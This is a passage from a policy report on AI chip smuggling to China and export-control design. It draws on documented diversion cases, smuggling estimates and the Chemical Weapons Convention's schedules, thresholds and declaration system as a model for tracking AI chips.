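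The two researchers relied largely on evidence from the Chinese market, where dealers advertise smuggled chips openly because selling them breaks no Chinese law. Their model multiplies the number of dealers by the number of chips each sells in a year. They also searched three online marketplaces and found 132 listings for controlled chips. They estimated from the stock sellers claimed to hold that about 100,000 of Nvidia's H100 chips were on offer in December 2024. CNAS (2025) describes these data as patchy and probably unreliable. Dealers can advertise stock they do not have, and two dealers can advertise the same servers, so the listings are better evidence that a market exists than of its size.

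The most recent estimate, from April 2026, is by Epoch AI, a research group that tracks computing trends. Its *Diversion and resale* (2026) puts the total smuggled by the end of 2025 at 660,000 H100-equivalents, with a 90 per cent range of 290,000 to 1.6 million. An H100-equivalent is the computing capacity of one H100, so a faster chip counts as more than one. The median estimate would be roughly a third of China's AI computing power and 3 per cent of the world's.

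That figure blends two calculations. One follows the dealer model and gives about 700,000. The other starts from a list of alleged diversions in 2024 and 2025, which together come to nearly 300,000 H100-equivalents, then corrects for false or exaggerated allegations and for diversions that nobody has discovered. It gives about 530,000. In simplified form it works like this:

total smuggled = known diversions that reached China ÷ share of all diversion discovered

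If 130,000 H100-equivalents from the known cases did reach China, and investigators discover a quarter of all diversion, which is Epoch AI's central guess, the total is 520,000. The total would be about 160,000 if they discover 80 per cent, and 1.3 million if they discover 10 per cent. Nobody has measured the discovery rate for chips, so Epoch AI based its guess partly on rates for tax evasion and corporate fraud. This is the weakest assumption in the estimate, and the researchers acknowledge that they cannot tell from the evidence whether the true rate is high or low.

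Two cases account for nearly nine-tenths of the computing power on the list. One is Megaspeed, described below, and the other is the Super Micro case, in which American prosecutors allege that employees of a server maker diverted $2.5 billion worth of servers. If Megaspeed's missing chips turned up in a warehouse in Malaysia, the listed total would fall by almost 40 per cent.

The three published estimates are close to one another, but they are not independent. Aqib Zakaria, an analyst at the newsletter ChinaTalk, reached 452,000 H100-equivalents by projecting forward Grunewald and Fist's 2024 figure, and Epoch AI took its dealer model from the same paper. All three therefore rest partly on the same thin reporting about a few dozen dealers. They give good reason to believe that the trade grew from perhaps a few thousand chips in 2023 to at least tens of thousands a year, but they do not show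 whether smuggling is a minor source of China's computing power or the main one.

The trade also responds to policy. In April 2025 the United States began requiring a licence for the H20, a weaker chip that Nvidia had designed to comply with earlier rules. The *Financial Times* reported that more than $1 billion worth of AI chips entered China illegally over roughly the next three months. Dealers were mostly offering the more powerful B200, which had never been legal to sell there.

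Nvidia has not published its own estimate. The company used to say that it had found no evidence of diversion, but on 3 December 2026 its chief executive, Jensen Huang, told the Senate Banking Committee that "computers are being smuggled with our chips in it" (Mollman, 2026, *Jensen Huang meets Senate scrutiny over AI and national security*). He blamed a "very complicated" supply chain (The Straits Times, 2026, *Nvidia chief Jensen Huang acknowledges chip smuggling in bruising Senate grilling*). In his written testimony, *Statement of Jensen Huang* (2026), he said he believed that Nvidia had never sold restricted chips to a customer it thought was diverting them, and that no company could stop smuggling alone.

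Huang's denial covers only what Nvidia believed about its direct customers, but most of the known diversions happened further down the chain. Senators repeatedly asked how many chips had gone to Megaspeed and got no number, according to McGuire's analysis for the Council on Foreign Relations, *After Jensen Huang's Testimony, Can Washington Stop AI Chip Smuggling?* (2026). In a closed interview with House investigators two days earlier, Huang answered "I do not recall" 138 times and "I don't know" 122 times, according to the investigators' count reported in PBS News' *Nvidia CEO Huang said he did not know or could not recall* (2026).

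### Three American cases

In November 2026 the Department of Commerce and Department of Justice (2026) counted seventeen defendants in six chip-smuggling investigations under the Trump administration. Three of the best-documented cases began with purchases inside the United States, where a sale to another American company needs no export licence.

Janford Realtor, a company in Tampa, Florida, did no real estate business despite its name. A November 2025 indictment alleges that four people used it as a front to buy Nvidia chips and export them to China. One of the four, who ran an electronics company in Alabama, allegedly supplied the hardware. Prosecutors say two shipments took 400 A100 chips to China between October 2024 and January 2025. Law enforcement disrupted two further attempts. According to Fortune (2026), one involved ten Hewlett Packard Enterprise supercomputers containing H100s,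 and the other involved 50 H200s.

In the Houston case, Hao Global, a Texas company, and its owner pleaded guilty in October 2025 to smuggling and unlawful exports. The Justice Department said they had used false shipping papers to export, or try to export, at least $160 million worth of H100 and H200 chips. Not all of these arrived. Based on the plea agreement, Epoch AI counts 1,776 chips that are believed to have reached China.

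Prosecutors charged two other men in linked cases. They allege that buyers told suppliers the chips were for customers in the United States or in third countries, and that workers in American warehouses then replaced Nvidia's labels with those of an invented company. The relabelling was not part of what Hao Global's owner admitted. If the allegation is true, an inspector who read only the boxes would have recorded a different product from a different maker, which shows why a printed label is a poor way to identify a chip.

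In the Los Angeles case, a criminal complaint from August 2025 accuses two people who ran ALX Solutions, a company in the suburb of El Monte, of exporting restricted chips without licences. Investigators found about twenty shipments to freight and logistics companies in Singapore and Malaysia, the declared destinations. None of those companies appeared to have paid for the goods. The money came from firms in Hong Kong and mainland China, including $1 million from a Chinese company in January 2024. Epoch AI estimates the total at about 1,600 H100s.

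The payments are the strongest evidence in the complaint, because a freight company has no use for AI chips and someone else was paying. But the shipping papers were in customs files and the payments were in bank records, and it took a criminal investigation to connect them. Iraq's purchases in the 1980s left similarly scattered records, which inspectors also found useful after the goods had gone.

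### The Keelung indictment

The fullest account of a diversion comes from Taiwan. On 24 August 2026 prosecutors in the port city of Keelung indicted eight people for breach of trust and forgery over the sale of servers containing Nvidia's B300, one of its most powerful chips. The defendants include a distribution manager at Nvidia's Taiwan office, two sales managers at Super Micro's Taiwan branch and the head of a local distributor. Taipei Times (2026) mentions a ninth defendant in a related case about money allegedly siphoned from the distributor. The courts have not ruled yet, so what follows is the prosecutors' version.

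Nvidia and Super Micro had stricter rules for these servers than most chemical exporters have had for precursors. Focus Taiwan's *8 indicted over illegal Nvidia server exports to China* (2026) explains that a buyer had to be on Nvidia's approved list, document the end user and end use, and agree not to resell. Staff from both companies had to visit the site for any order of more than eight servers. Flying Tiger, a Taiwanese company, got onto the approved list in a way prosecutors have not disclosed and ordered 130 servers.

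The servers were supposed to go into a Chief Telecom data centre that had too little electricity and bandwidth for 130 of them, and the defendants allegedly knew this. According to TNW (2026), the Nvidia manager and a Super Micro employee took "unsuspecting" colleagues to a data centre and hid that Flying Tiger had never leased enough space there. The Nvidia manager then reported the check as complete, and Super Micro approved the sale.

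| Transaction | Servers | What happened, according to the prosecutors |
|---|---|---|
| First | 2 | Both reached China |
| Second | 64 | All reached China |
| Third | 64 | 8 reached China through Japan and Hong Kong; the authorities seized 56 in Taiwan |

In total, 74 servers reached China, carrying nearly 600 chips at eight per server. ABC News' *Taiwan charges 9 over AI server exports to China* (2026) reports that 50 went through Indonesia, 16 went straight to China, and eight went through Japan with the help of a company that some of the defendants had set up there. Super Micro said its cooperation with the Taiwanese authorities had led to the arrests of its two former employees. Nvidia said it would help the authorities resolve the allegations.

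The profits explain why people inside the companies might take the risk. B300 servers have sold in China for around $1 million each, close to double the American price, TNW reports. The head of Flying Tiger, who is still at large, allegedly received more than $21.2 million from the 74 servers, or about $286,000 each. After the original buyer could not pay, the distributor's chief executive is said to have found another Chinese customer, which suggests that buyers were not hard to find.

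### Megaspeed

Megaspeed, a cloud company in Singapore, is the largest case of chips that nobody has publicly accounted for. No court has found that it diverted any. The official account comes from the joint statement by the Departments of Commerce and Justice. Commerce opened an investigation in 2024 and asked Nvidia for its sales records in May 2025. In June, Nvidia put Megaspeed on its "no sell" list, and American agents visited the company with Singaporean officers and interviewed its chief executive. The Justice Department then took the lead in a criminal investigation, which was still open in November 2026. EconoTimes' *U.S. Commerce Pauses Megaspeed Inquiry After Justice Department Request* (2026) noted that no charges against Megaspeed or Nvidia had been reported by 11 November.

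According to *New York Times* reporting summarised by McGuire, Megaspeed became a certified Nvidia cloud provider in November 2023. Three weeks earlier, the Commerce Department had blocked AI chip sales to companies headquartered in China, wherever they operated. Four days before the certification, ownership of Megaspeed passed to a newly formed Singaporean entity. Megaspeed had no customers at the time and ended the year with $5.7 million in cash. It then won a large commitment from Alibaba, raised billions of dollars and spent them on AI chips. Suppliers shipped the chips without a licence because the buyer was Singaporean on paper.

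Bloomberg reported that Megaspeed had imported at least 136,000 Nvidia processors by November 2025, and that Nvidia had catalogued equipment equal to about 86,000 at the company's sites. The case for diversion rests largely on this gap of about 50,000 processors, enough to fill more than 6,000 eight-chip servers. The gap shows that the known inventory is incomplete, but not that the chips are in China. Some may have been in storage, in transit, or at sites the inspectors never saw. Epoch AI allows for this in its model, where the number of diverted Megaspeed chips falls as low as zero in some runs.

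Huang told the senators that he had not believed Megaspeed was diverting chips. According to Mollman, he said Nvidia ended sales because Megaspeed "did not want us to look at some of the boxes" during data centre inspections. But the government had asked for the company's records a month before sales stopped, so Nvidia may not have acted on the inspections alone.

The "no sell" list covered only Nvidia's own sales, and Megaspeed reportedly kept receiving chips from other Nvidia customers. McGuire names one possible supplier, Aivres, the American affiliate of the blacklisted Chinese server maker Inspur. Aivres could buy AI chips without a licence because American rules did not prohibit selling them to a Chinese-owned company inside the United States. One seller kept supplying Iraq's mustard gas programme after all the others had withdrawn, and AI chips have many more owners who might do the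 same.

On 16 November 2026, six days after the *New York Times* published its account, the US government issued a rule requiring a licence to export AI chips to Singapore, Malaysia, Thailand, Indonesia and Brazil. Tom's Hardware's *Malaysia and Singapore step up Nvidia AI chip probes* reports charges against a Chinese national over 917 smuggled servers and an inventory audit by the company at the centre of the affair. A complete audit could do more than the Senate hearing to establish whether the 50,000 chips are missing, if outsiders can check it against serial numbers.

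### What Chinese universities bought

Chinese public institutions publish notices of what they buy, even when US law forbids anyone to sell it to them. Northwestern Polytechnical University in Xian, which does research on military aircraft and missiles, has been on the US Entity List, a trade blacklist, since 2001. On 21 October 2026 it posted a notice that it had bought two H200 chips for 874,700 yuan from a little-known local supplier. Reuters found the notice while reviewing 26 procurement and corporate records from that year, and AsiaOne republished its report as *Military-linked Chinese university bought Nvidia H200 chips despite US blacklist, records show* (2026). Other records concern rented access to chips in someone else's servers.

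EconoTimes' *Chinese University on U.S. Entity List Names Supplier for Two Nvidia H200* (2026) points out that the official purchase notice confirms neither the delivery nor the origin of the cards, so it does not prove smuggling. Since January 2026 Washington has licensed some H200 exports to China case by case, though not to blacklisted institutions. The two cards might therefore have been smuggled in, or they might have entered lawfully for another customer and changed hands afterwards. Either route would defeat the blacklist, but border controls could have stopped only the smuggling.

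Other reviews suggest that the case is not unusual. CNN found at least six blacklisted universities that had reported buying restricted Nvidia chips, according to Political Wire's *Blacklisted Chinese Universities Procured Nvidia Chips* (2026). The Wire China identified 23 Chinese companies that Nvidia had named as partners and that had won contracts from blacklisted buyers since 2022. Not all of the contracts involved Nvidia products, so the finding is more about business relationships than chips.

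The quantities in these records are small. The *AI Chips Fact Sheet* (2026) from C4ADS, an American non-profit that investigates illicit networks, found at least 56 restricted chips, worth $1.7 million, in contracts from July 2025 to mid-January 2026. That is fewer than Nvidia fits into one of its large racks. The chips were often listed within big orders covering many products and vendors, so a search could easily miss some. Large private buyers have no duty to publish comparable records. The records are therefore useful for identifying end users but are almost no help in estimating the size of the trade.

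### Which routes match those for chemicals

The people accused in these cases used mostly old methods. Janford Realtor gave suppliers an acceptable customer, as Imhausen's project in Hong Kong had. Flying Tiger was allegedly a false end user like those Iraq's brokers provided. The Los Angeles shipments, which named a forwarder instead of the user, resemble Alcolac's sale to an office in Singapore. Iraq and Libya combined such tactics, and CSIS's *Mapping the Chip Smuggling Pipeline and Improving Export Control Compliance* argues that chip smugglers do too, and that officials underestimate evasion because they look at the tactics one at a time.

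| Case | Apparent customer | Where sellers and officials lost control | Standing of the evidence |
|---|---|---|---|
| Tampa | A Florida company | At export from the United States | Indictment |
| Houston | Customers in the United States or third countries | In American warehouses and export papers | Guilty pleas by one company and its owner; charges against two others |
| Los Angeles | Freight companies in Singapore and Malaysia | After delivery to the freight companies | Criminal complaint |
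| Keelung | A Taiwanese company on Nvidia's approved list | At the site check, before delivery | Indictment |
| Megaspeed | A Singaporean cloud provider | Unclear; possibly after import | Open criminal investigation |

In every case, the first sale looked lawful to at least some of the people who approved it, and the goods were diverted later. This pattern partly reflects selection, because refused sales of chips, like those of chemicals, seldom become public. Still, it limits what better screening of first buyers can do. CSIS proposes that the US government certify chip distributors and require exporters to use approved shipping companies. The shipping rule would have addressed the Tampa and Los Angeles cases fairly directly. Keelung already had an approved list and a compulsory site visit, but prosecutors say the manager responsible for the check was part of the scheme.

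The high price of AI servers helps smugglers. One B300 server fetches about five times the declared value of all 120 tons of thiodiglycol in Alcolac's intercepted cargo. But servers are also bulky and need a lot of electricity, which helps enforcement, because a false end user has to account for a building, a lease and a power supply as well as a purpose. Officials could not easily show that a pesticide company's order for 500 tonnes of a chemical was too large, whereas an engineer could have worked out in an afternoon that Chief Telecom's site could not run 130 servers.

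The larger difference is that AI chips have a resale market. Iraq bought for its own weapons programme, and only a few other governments, including Iran's and Libya's, were looking for similar goods. A chip smuggler can sell to dozens of dealers, who supply universities, start-ups and large companies. He does not need a buyer before he starts, and the final user may never meet anyone who broke American law. The chip trade is also easier to study than the chemical one, because dealers advertise and universities publish what they buy.

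Chips also stay useful long after the sale. Nvidia introduced the A100 in 2020, yet the Tampa defendants allegedly found it worth smuggling in late 2024, and Northwestern Polytechnical was still renting A100s in 2026. A check at the time of sale therefore covers far less of the period of risk for a chip than for a precursor. An honest first owner can pass every inspection, then replace its servers and sell the old ones to a dealer unknown to Nvidia.

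## Choosing which chips to list and where to set thresholds

No agency could monitor every processor throughout its working life, so officials have to decide which chips to cover and how many a site may hold before its owner must report them. The CWC's negotiators faced the same choice with chemicals and wrote schedules and quantity limits into the treaty.

### How the CWC sorts chemicals

A chemical's schedule depends on how useful it would be for weapons and how much of it industry needs. The guidelines in the OPCW's *Annex on Chemicals* reserve Schedule 1 mainly for chemicals that have been used as weapons, their close structural relatives, and precursors one stage away from a finished agent, provided they have little or no peaceful use. Schedule 2 is for chemicals that pose a significant risk but that industry does not make in large commercial quantities. Schedule 3 is for chemicals that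 industry may make in bulk, and these can still be very dangerous. Phosgene, for example, killed soldiers in the First World War, but it is in Schedule 3 because plastics makers use so much of it.

A chemical's schedule determines how much of it a site can handle before the site must file a declaration, and how much more before the site becomes subject to routine inspection. The limits below come from the Verification Annex, as printed in the OPCW's *Chemical Weapons Convention* and, for Schedule 2, in the US Chemical Weapons Convention Web Site's *Annex on Implementation and Verification, Part VII*. Members later agreed on the percentages for mixtures. All quantities are per year.

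| Category | Declaration above | Routine inspection above | Mixtures exempt from declaration |
|---|---|---|---|
| Schedule 1 | 100 g for research or medicine; any amount for protection against chemical weapons | Same as for declaration | No percentage set |
| Schedule 2A, chemicals marked with a star | 1 kg | 10 kg | 1% or less; up to 10% if the amount is below the inspection limit |
| Schedule 2A, other toxic chemicals | 100 kg | 1 tonne | As above |
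| Schedule 2B, precursors | 1 tonne | 10 tonnes | 30% or less |
| Schedule 3 | 30 tonnes | 200 tonnes | 30% or less |
| Unlisted organic chemicals with phosphorus, sulphur or fluorine | 30 tonnes of one chemical | 200 tonnes of one chemical | Not applicable |
| Other unlisted organic chemicals | 200 tonnes in total | 200 tonnes in total | Not applicable |

Schedule 1 also has a ceiling. No country may hold more than one tonne of these chemicals in total, for any purpose.

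The gap between the two limits keeps the inspectors' workload manageable without hiding smaller users. Britain sets no lower limit for reporting Schedule 2 and 3 chemicals to the government. The Department for Energy Security and Net Zero's *Annual Report for 2025 on the Operation of the Chemical Weapons Act* (2026) shows that nine organisations made full declarations for Schedule 2 that year and none made them for Schedule 3. Another 253 reported smaller amounts, which went to the OPCW only as part of national totals.

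The limits would have covered some past diversions better than others. Thiodiglycol, the mustard gas precursor that Iraq bought in the 1980s, is now in Schedule 2B. A plant that used the 500 tonnes from Phillips Petroleum in a year would use fifty times the inspection limit, but inspectors would visit only if the country had joined the treaty and declared the plant. Isopropanol is unlisted, so a large producer must declare its plant but a buyer need not declare anything. The recipient of the 96 tonnes that Belgian companies sent to Syria would not have had to declare them.

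Members took longer to agree on rules for mixtures. The treaty exempts low concentrations unless the chemical is easy to recover and its total weight makes it a risk, but it left the percentages to later negotiation. Members agreed on 30 per cent for Schedule 2B and Schedule 3 in the OPCW's *Guidelines Regarding Low Concentration Limits for Declarations* (2000). They did not agree on limits for the more dangerous chemicals in Schedule 2A until they adopted the OPCW's *Guidelines Regarding Low-Concentration Limits for Declarations of Schedule 2A and 2A\* Chemicals* (2009). In its *Fifteenth Survey on the Implementation of Decision C-14/DEC.4* (2025), the OPCW was still asking governments whether they had put the 2009 rule into effect. If some have not, a company may have to declare a mixture in one country but not in another.

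### Why the schedules do not define the crime

Article II of the treaty treats all toxic chemicals and their precursors as chemical weapons unless they meet two conditions. The owner must intend them for a permitted purpose, such as industry, farming, medicine or protection, and their types and quantities must fit that purpose. This rule, known as the general purpose criterion, prevents a poison from being legal just because the schedules omit it. The condition on quantities gives inspectors something to measure, since they cannot observe intentions. A few grams of nerve agent are consistent with testing gas masks, but several tonnes are not.

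Chlorine is not on any of the treaty's schedules, and waterworks around the world use it. In 2023, OPCW investigators concluded that there were reasonable grounds to believe the Syrian air force had dropped it on the town of Douma in 2018, which would be a clear breach of the treaty. Epibatidine, a naturally occurring poison, is not on the schedules either. B.T.'s *EU sanktionerer personer for udvikling af gift fundet i Navalnyjs krop* (2026) reported that the European Union sanctioned six Russians in July 2026 for alleged involvement in developing chemical weapons, particularly epibatidine. Tests had found the poison in samples from the body of Alexei Navalny, the Russian opposition politician who died in 2024.

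Inspectors use the schedules to decide where to look first, because nobody could examine the purposes of every company that owns something toxic. The lists can be incomplete because misusing an unlisted chemical is still illegal. But governments have to discover that misuse by other means, such as intelligence or a hospital sample, because no company files a declaration that names the chemical.

An AI agreement would need a similar backstop. Daley's hypothetical agreement between the United States and China applies to large training runs on covered chips, so a government could avoid its terms by using other hardware. A broader clause could forbid any undeclared run above the limit, whatever the hardware. The difficulty is that governments agree on what poison must never be used for but not on which AI models nobody should train. The amount of computation is a substitute for that judgement,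 and what a given amount indicates about a model changes from year to year.

### How chemical lists fall behind

The CWC's schedules did not change between April 1997 and June 2020. Kelle (2022), in *Adding Novichok Nerve Agents to the CWC Annex on Chemicals*, notes that open publications had meanwhile carried claims about Novichoks, nerve agents that Soviet scientists had reportedly studied and that were more toxic than those in Schedule 1. Members took up the matter only after the poisoning of Sergei Skripal, a former Russian spy, and his daughter in Salisbury, England, in March 2018.

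Canada, the Netherlands and the United States proposed adding the agents to Schedule 1. Kimball's *CWC States Update List of Banned Chemicals* reports that Russia objected at first but changed its position after the other members accepted Russia's proposal to list further chemicals. The OPCW's *Statement by the Director-General in Response to the Adoption of Two Decisions* (2019) records that both proposals passed by consensus and needed no national ratification. Together, the proposals added three families of related chemicals and one individual chemical.

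The change took effect on 7 June 2020, 27 months after the Salisbury attack. The first annual declarations of past work with the new chemicals were due on 31 March 2021, according to the OPCW's *Guidance for States Parties on Article VI Declaration Obligations and Inspections* (2020). By then the list had proved incomplete. In August 2020, ten weeks after the change took effect, Navalny survived a poisoning. The OPCW (2020) reported that the substance in his blood and urine resembled the newly listed agents but was not itself on the schedules. States therefore had no duty to declare it, although the general ban still covered it.

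Drug traffickers use unlisted chemicals deliberately and much more often. Their suppliers sell what the INCB calls designer precursors, which are chemicals closely related to a listed substance that serve the same purpose and usually have no lawful use. Between 2014 and 2020, governments added five such substitutes for stimulant precursors to the stricter of the drug convention's two tables, in three rounds, and suppliers moved on to others.

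The Board then recommended listing groups of related chemicals together. In March 2024 the UN Commission on Narcotic Drugs, which decides on such recommendations, added two series of stimulant precursors, 16 chemicals in all, so that a supplier could not evade the controls just by switching to the next chemical in the series. The Board also keeps a watch list of unlisted chemicals, defined broadly enough to cover many derivatives, and encourages companies to refuse suspicious orders for them.

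Listing a whole group of chemicals costs industry little when none of them has a lawful use. Listing a whole group of AI chips would cost far more, because each model just below the threshold has legitimate customers.

### Scoring a chip

American rules define controlled chips by performance instead of by name. The main measure is total processing performance (TPP):

TPP = trillions of operations per second × bit length of each operation

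An H100 can perform about 1,979 trillion 8-bit operations per second, so its TPP is 1,979 × 8, or about 15,800. At 16 bits it performs half as many operations per second, but the bit length doubles, so the TPP is almost the same. BIS uses the highest score a chip reaches at any bit length, so a maker can't report a lower score by choosing a different one.

The rules also use performance density, which is TPP divided by the processor's silicon area in square millimetres. The H100's silicon covers 814 square millimetres, so its performance density is about 19.4. BIS added this measure in October 2023 because buyers could otherwise combine many small, efficient chips that each fell below the TPP limit.

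The first rule, in October 2022, covered a chip only if it had a total processing performance (TPP) of at least 4,800 and could exchange data with other chips at 600 gigabytes per second or more. Nvidia responded with the A800 and H800, which kept the processing speed of the A100 and H100 but had slower links. A year later BIS dropped the link-speed requirement and added density limits for less powerful chips. Nvidia then designed the H20, with a TPP of 2,368, below one limit of 2,400, and a density of 2.9, below another of 3.2.

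| Chip | TPP | Performance density | Link speed (GB/s) | Memory speed (TB/s) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A100 | 4,992 | 6.0 | 600 | 2.0 |
| A800, for the 2022 rule | 4,992 | 6.0 | 400 | 2.0 |
| H100 | 15,832 | 19.4 | 900 | 3.35 |
| H800, for the 2022 rule | 15,832 | 19.4 | 400 | 3.35 |
| H20, for the 2023 rule | 2,368 | 2.9 | 900 | 4.0 |

These redesigns were lawful, and Nvidia sold the chips openly. They resemble designer precursors only in that the maker could see from a published limit exactly what to change. The H800 was worse than the H100 only in link speed, so the 2022 rule did little to restrict processing power. The 2023 rule did restrict it, since the H20 had about 15 per cent of the H100's TPP, a serious handicap for training large models.

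However, the H20's memory was faster than the H100's, and memory speed often matters more than calculation speed when a chip runs a trained model. In *Toward a Global Regime for Compute Governance*, Al Ramiah, Koopmanschap and colleagues (2025) recommend memory and link speed as secondary checks because they consider these measures too complex and variable to be a clear trigger. The H20 is a good reason to give them more weight. When Washington required a licence for the H20 in April 2025, the new restriction referred to memory and link speed. The January 2026 rule that opened case-by-case licensing of the H200 set limits on both TPP and memory speed.

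BIS has also adopted something close to listing by group. Chip factories and packaging companies must presume that an advanced processor is a controlled data-centre chip if its designer is neither approved nor authorised. They can overcome the presumption only in specified ways, which the November 2026 rule narrowed, according to Morrison Foerster's *BIS Issues Interim Final Rule Targeting GPU Remote Access* (2026). The presumption can cover a design that no official has seen before, but it works only if the factory obeys American law.

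### Fixed limits and better algorithms

A limit on computation can become outdated even if nobody redesigns a chip, because developers keep finding ways to train an equally capable model with fewer operations. Ho and colleagues (December 2025), in *A Rosetta Stone for AI Benchmarks*, estimated the gain at about sixfold a year. At that rate:

computation needed after *t* years = computation needed today ÷ 6^*t*

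The table applies this to a model that takes 10^26 operations to train today. It assumes a 90-day run on H100s that perform 8-bit operations at 40 per cent of their peak speed.

| Years from now | Operations needed | H100s needed |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 10^26 | about 16,000 |
| 1 | 1.7 × 10^25 | about 2,700 |
| 2 | 2.8 × 10^24 | about 450 |
| 3 | 4.6 × 10^23 | about 75 |

The rate may not last, and methods that save computation in the largest runs may save less in small ones, but the effect is already visible. A US executive order of October 2023, since revoked, required developers to report training runs above 10^26 operations. In *Measuring model capabilities for pacing the frontier* (December 2026), Jared Kaplan, chief science officer of the AI company Anthropic, wrote that most of its Claude models released in 2026 used less computation than that, including some that advanced the frontier.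 He attributed most of the recent growth in capabilities to better algorithms. A reporting rule fixed at 10^26 would have missed some of the year's strongest models. Kaplan also called computing power "perhaps the most important resource" for AI research, so his figures weaken the case for a fixed threshold but not for counting chips.

As hardware gets faster, a fixed limit on individual chips covers more and more ordinary products. By October 2023, the 4,800 limit already covered Nvidia's RTX 4090, a graphics card for video games with a TPP of about 5,300. A fixed limit on training runs has the opposite problem, since it misses a growing number of capable models.

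Al Ramiah and colleagues propose that an expert panel revise the limits regularly. The panel could lower a limit when a model matches earlier performance on a broad set of tests with less computation. They cite the European Union, where the Commission can change the AI Act's computation threshold without full parliamentary approval.

The CWC's procedure would be too slow. If the computation needed for a given model fell sixfold each year, it would fall by a factor of more than fifty in the 27 months between the Salisbury attack and the amended schedule, and by a factor of 2.4 during the 180-day notice period alone. Governments may hesitate to let a panel change rules worth billions of dollars to their companies. They could instead agree in advance that a limit on training runs will fall by a set factor each year unless members vote to stop it.

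### A three-tier chip list

No AI chip would meet the criteria for Schedule 1, because all of them have extensive peaceful uses. A chip list could still borrow the CWC's practice of matching the burden to the risk, with three tiers along these lines:

| Tier | Contents | What the owner or maker declares | Nearest CWC category |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | Data-centre chips with a TPP of 4,800 or more, or with very fast memory | Every chip | Schedule 1, without its ceiling |
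| 2 | Data-centre chips with a TPP of 1,600 to 4,800, and high-bandwidth memory not yet attached to a processor | Chips above a set number per site; all production and sales of memory | Schedule 2 |
| 3 | Any other chips, once a site's combined TPP passes a limit | The site and its total capacity | Other chemical production facilities |

The main objection to tier 1 is its size. Epoch AI's smuggling estimate implies that there were about 22 million H100-equivalents worldwide at the end of 2025. Most belonged to ordinary companies, and a complete list would show rivals how much capacity each had. Chipmakers would also have a reason to design chips just below the limit, as Nvidia did with the H20. A separate limit on memory speed would make this harder, and tier 2 would cover many of the chips designed this way.

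Memory belongs in tier 2 because it is the closest thing to a precursor in the chip supply chain. Few companies make it, chipmakers use it up in assembly, and US rules already list it separately. Tracking memory would also help check tier 1 declarations. An H100 has five working stacks of memory, so a packaging plant that received a million stacks should have produced about 200,000 H100s. If it declared far fewer, that would suggest undeclared chips.

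This calculation is subject to measurement errors like those for bulk chemicals, because some stacks fail during assembly and different chips need different numbers of them. If inspectors could not account for one per cent of a million stacks, the missing 10,000 would be enough for 2,000 H100s. Designers could also switch to slower, unlisted kinds of memory. The lower limit for chips would cover many older, cheaper products that pose little risk individually.

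Tier 3 is needed because weaker, unlisted chips can be combined into a cluster powerful enough to matter, which is the reverse of diluting a listed chemical in a mixture. By TPP, fewer than seven H20s match one H100. The November 2026 US rule on remote access is a precedent, since it applies above a combined 12 million TPP and counts linked data centres together.

Adding up TPP exaggerates what a pool of weak chips can do, because the chips lose time exchanging data. A TPP total also cannot distinguish a film studio from an AI developer. The limit would be hard to maintain. If it began at the equivalent of 1,000 H100s and fell sixfold a year to keep pace with better algorithms, it would reach 28 H100s after two years and cover many university departments. Two separate limits, as in the CWC, would ease the burden, because small sites would only file a declaration and inspectors would concentrate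 on sites large enough to train an advanced model soon.

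## Declaring sites, counting chips and matching transfer records

A control list has no effect until owners report what they hold. Under the CWC, they report to a national authority, which every member government must set up, and the authority sends a declaration to the OPCW. The OPCW therefore starts with no better picture of an industry than the national government has. An international body that counted AI chips would probably start in the same position, but it could ask for individual serial numbers.

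### A year of declarations

Britain's national authority, part of the Department for Energy Security and Net Zero, deals with about 350 organisations a year. Companies, universities and individuals who work with certain toxic chemicals must by law supply information on request and admit OPCW inspectors. They enter their figures in a secure online database, and the authority sends the national declaration through the OPCW's secure system.

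Sites above the limits report on scheduled chemicals twice, first on what they expect to do in the coming year and later on what they did. The plans give the OPCW time to choose sites for inspection while production is still going on. Makers of unlisted organic chemicals report only on the past year. Britain met all three of its main deadlines in 2025:

| Declaration | Deadline | Britain filed |
|---|---|---|
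| Past activities in 2024 | 31 March 2025 | 18 March 2025 |
| Schedule 1 plans for 2026 | 2 October 2025 | 20 August 2025 |
| Schedule 2 and 3 plans for 2026 | 1 November 2025 | 23 September 2025 |

For Schedule 1 chemicals, governments must declare production, acquisition, consumption, storage and trade. For Schedule 2 they must declare production, processing, consumption and trade, and for Schedule 3 only production and trade. Schedule 3 declarations do not cover what happened to a chemical after it was made or imported, so nobody can work out a full material balance from them.

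In 1998, 153 British organisations declared plants that made unlisted organic chemicals, and in 2025, 66 did. The most likely explanation is that plants closed or merged. But the figures would look the same if some owners had stopped reporting. The authority would need tax records, environmental permits or a site visit to tell which had happened.

Worldwide, such plants make up most of the facilities that governments had declared to the OPCW by the end of 2024:

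| Type of facility | Declared | Large enough for routine inspection | Countries reporting them |
|---|---|---|---|
| Schedule 1 | 28 | 28 | 24 |
| Schedule 2 | 457 | 229 | 37 |
| Schedule 3 | 400 | 374 | 35 |
| Other chemical production facilities | 4,617 | 4,441 | 80 |
| Total | 5,502 | 5,072 | 80 |

Many governments are less punctual than Britain. In 2024, 76 of the 102 that declared their past activities did so on time (74.5 per cent). Among the 88 that had something to declare, the share was 77 per cent (OPCW, 2025). According to the OPCW's newest figures, 72 governments met the deadline of 31 March 2026 for activities in 2025, compared with 76 a year earlier. Much of the lateness looks like ordinary administrative delay. Of the 25 that filed late for 2024, twelve were less than a month late. Belgium was one day late and Kuwait was 364 days late.

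A missing declaration is harder to interpret. About 90 members filed nothing for 2024. Most of them probably had nothing to declare, and the treaty lets such governments send a nil declaration but does not require it (OPCW, 2025). But some may lack the legal power to find out what their companies hold. In a March 2026 note, the OPCW (2026) counted 26 members that had not reported adopting any law to carry out the treaty, and another 36 whose laws covered only some of the basic measures.

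Declarations also contain many errors. After 108 of their 200 industrial inspections in 2024, inspectors recommended that the government add information to its declarations. Three more visits were to plants that didn't qualify for inspection, because of errors in their declarations. Most of these mistakes seem to have been minor. Site visits are a good way to find them, but routine visits can't find a site that nobody has declared.

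### What Syria left out

A declaration is correct if everything in it is true, and complete if it includes everything the treaty covers. Syria's declaration shows how much the two can differ. When Syria joined the CWC in 2013, it declared about 1,300 tonnes of chemicals. The OPCW's *Progress in the Elimination of the Syrian Chemical Weapons Programme* (2026) records that other member countries destroyed all the declared chemicals that left Syria in 2014, and that inspectors verified the destruction of all 27 production facilities Syria had declared.

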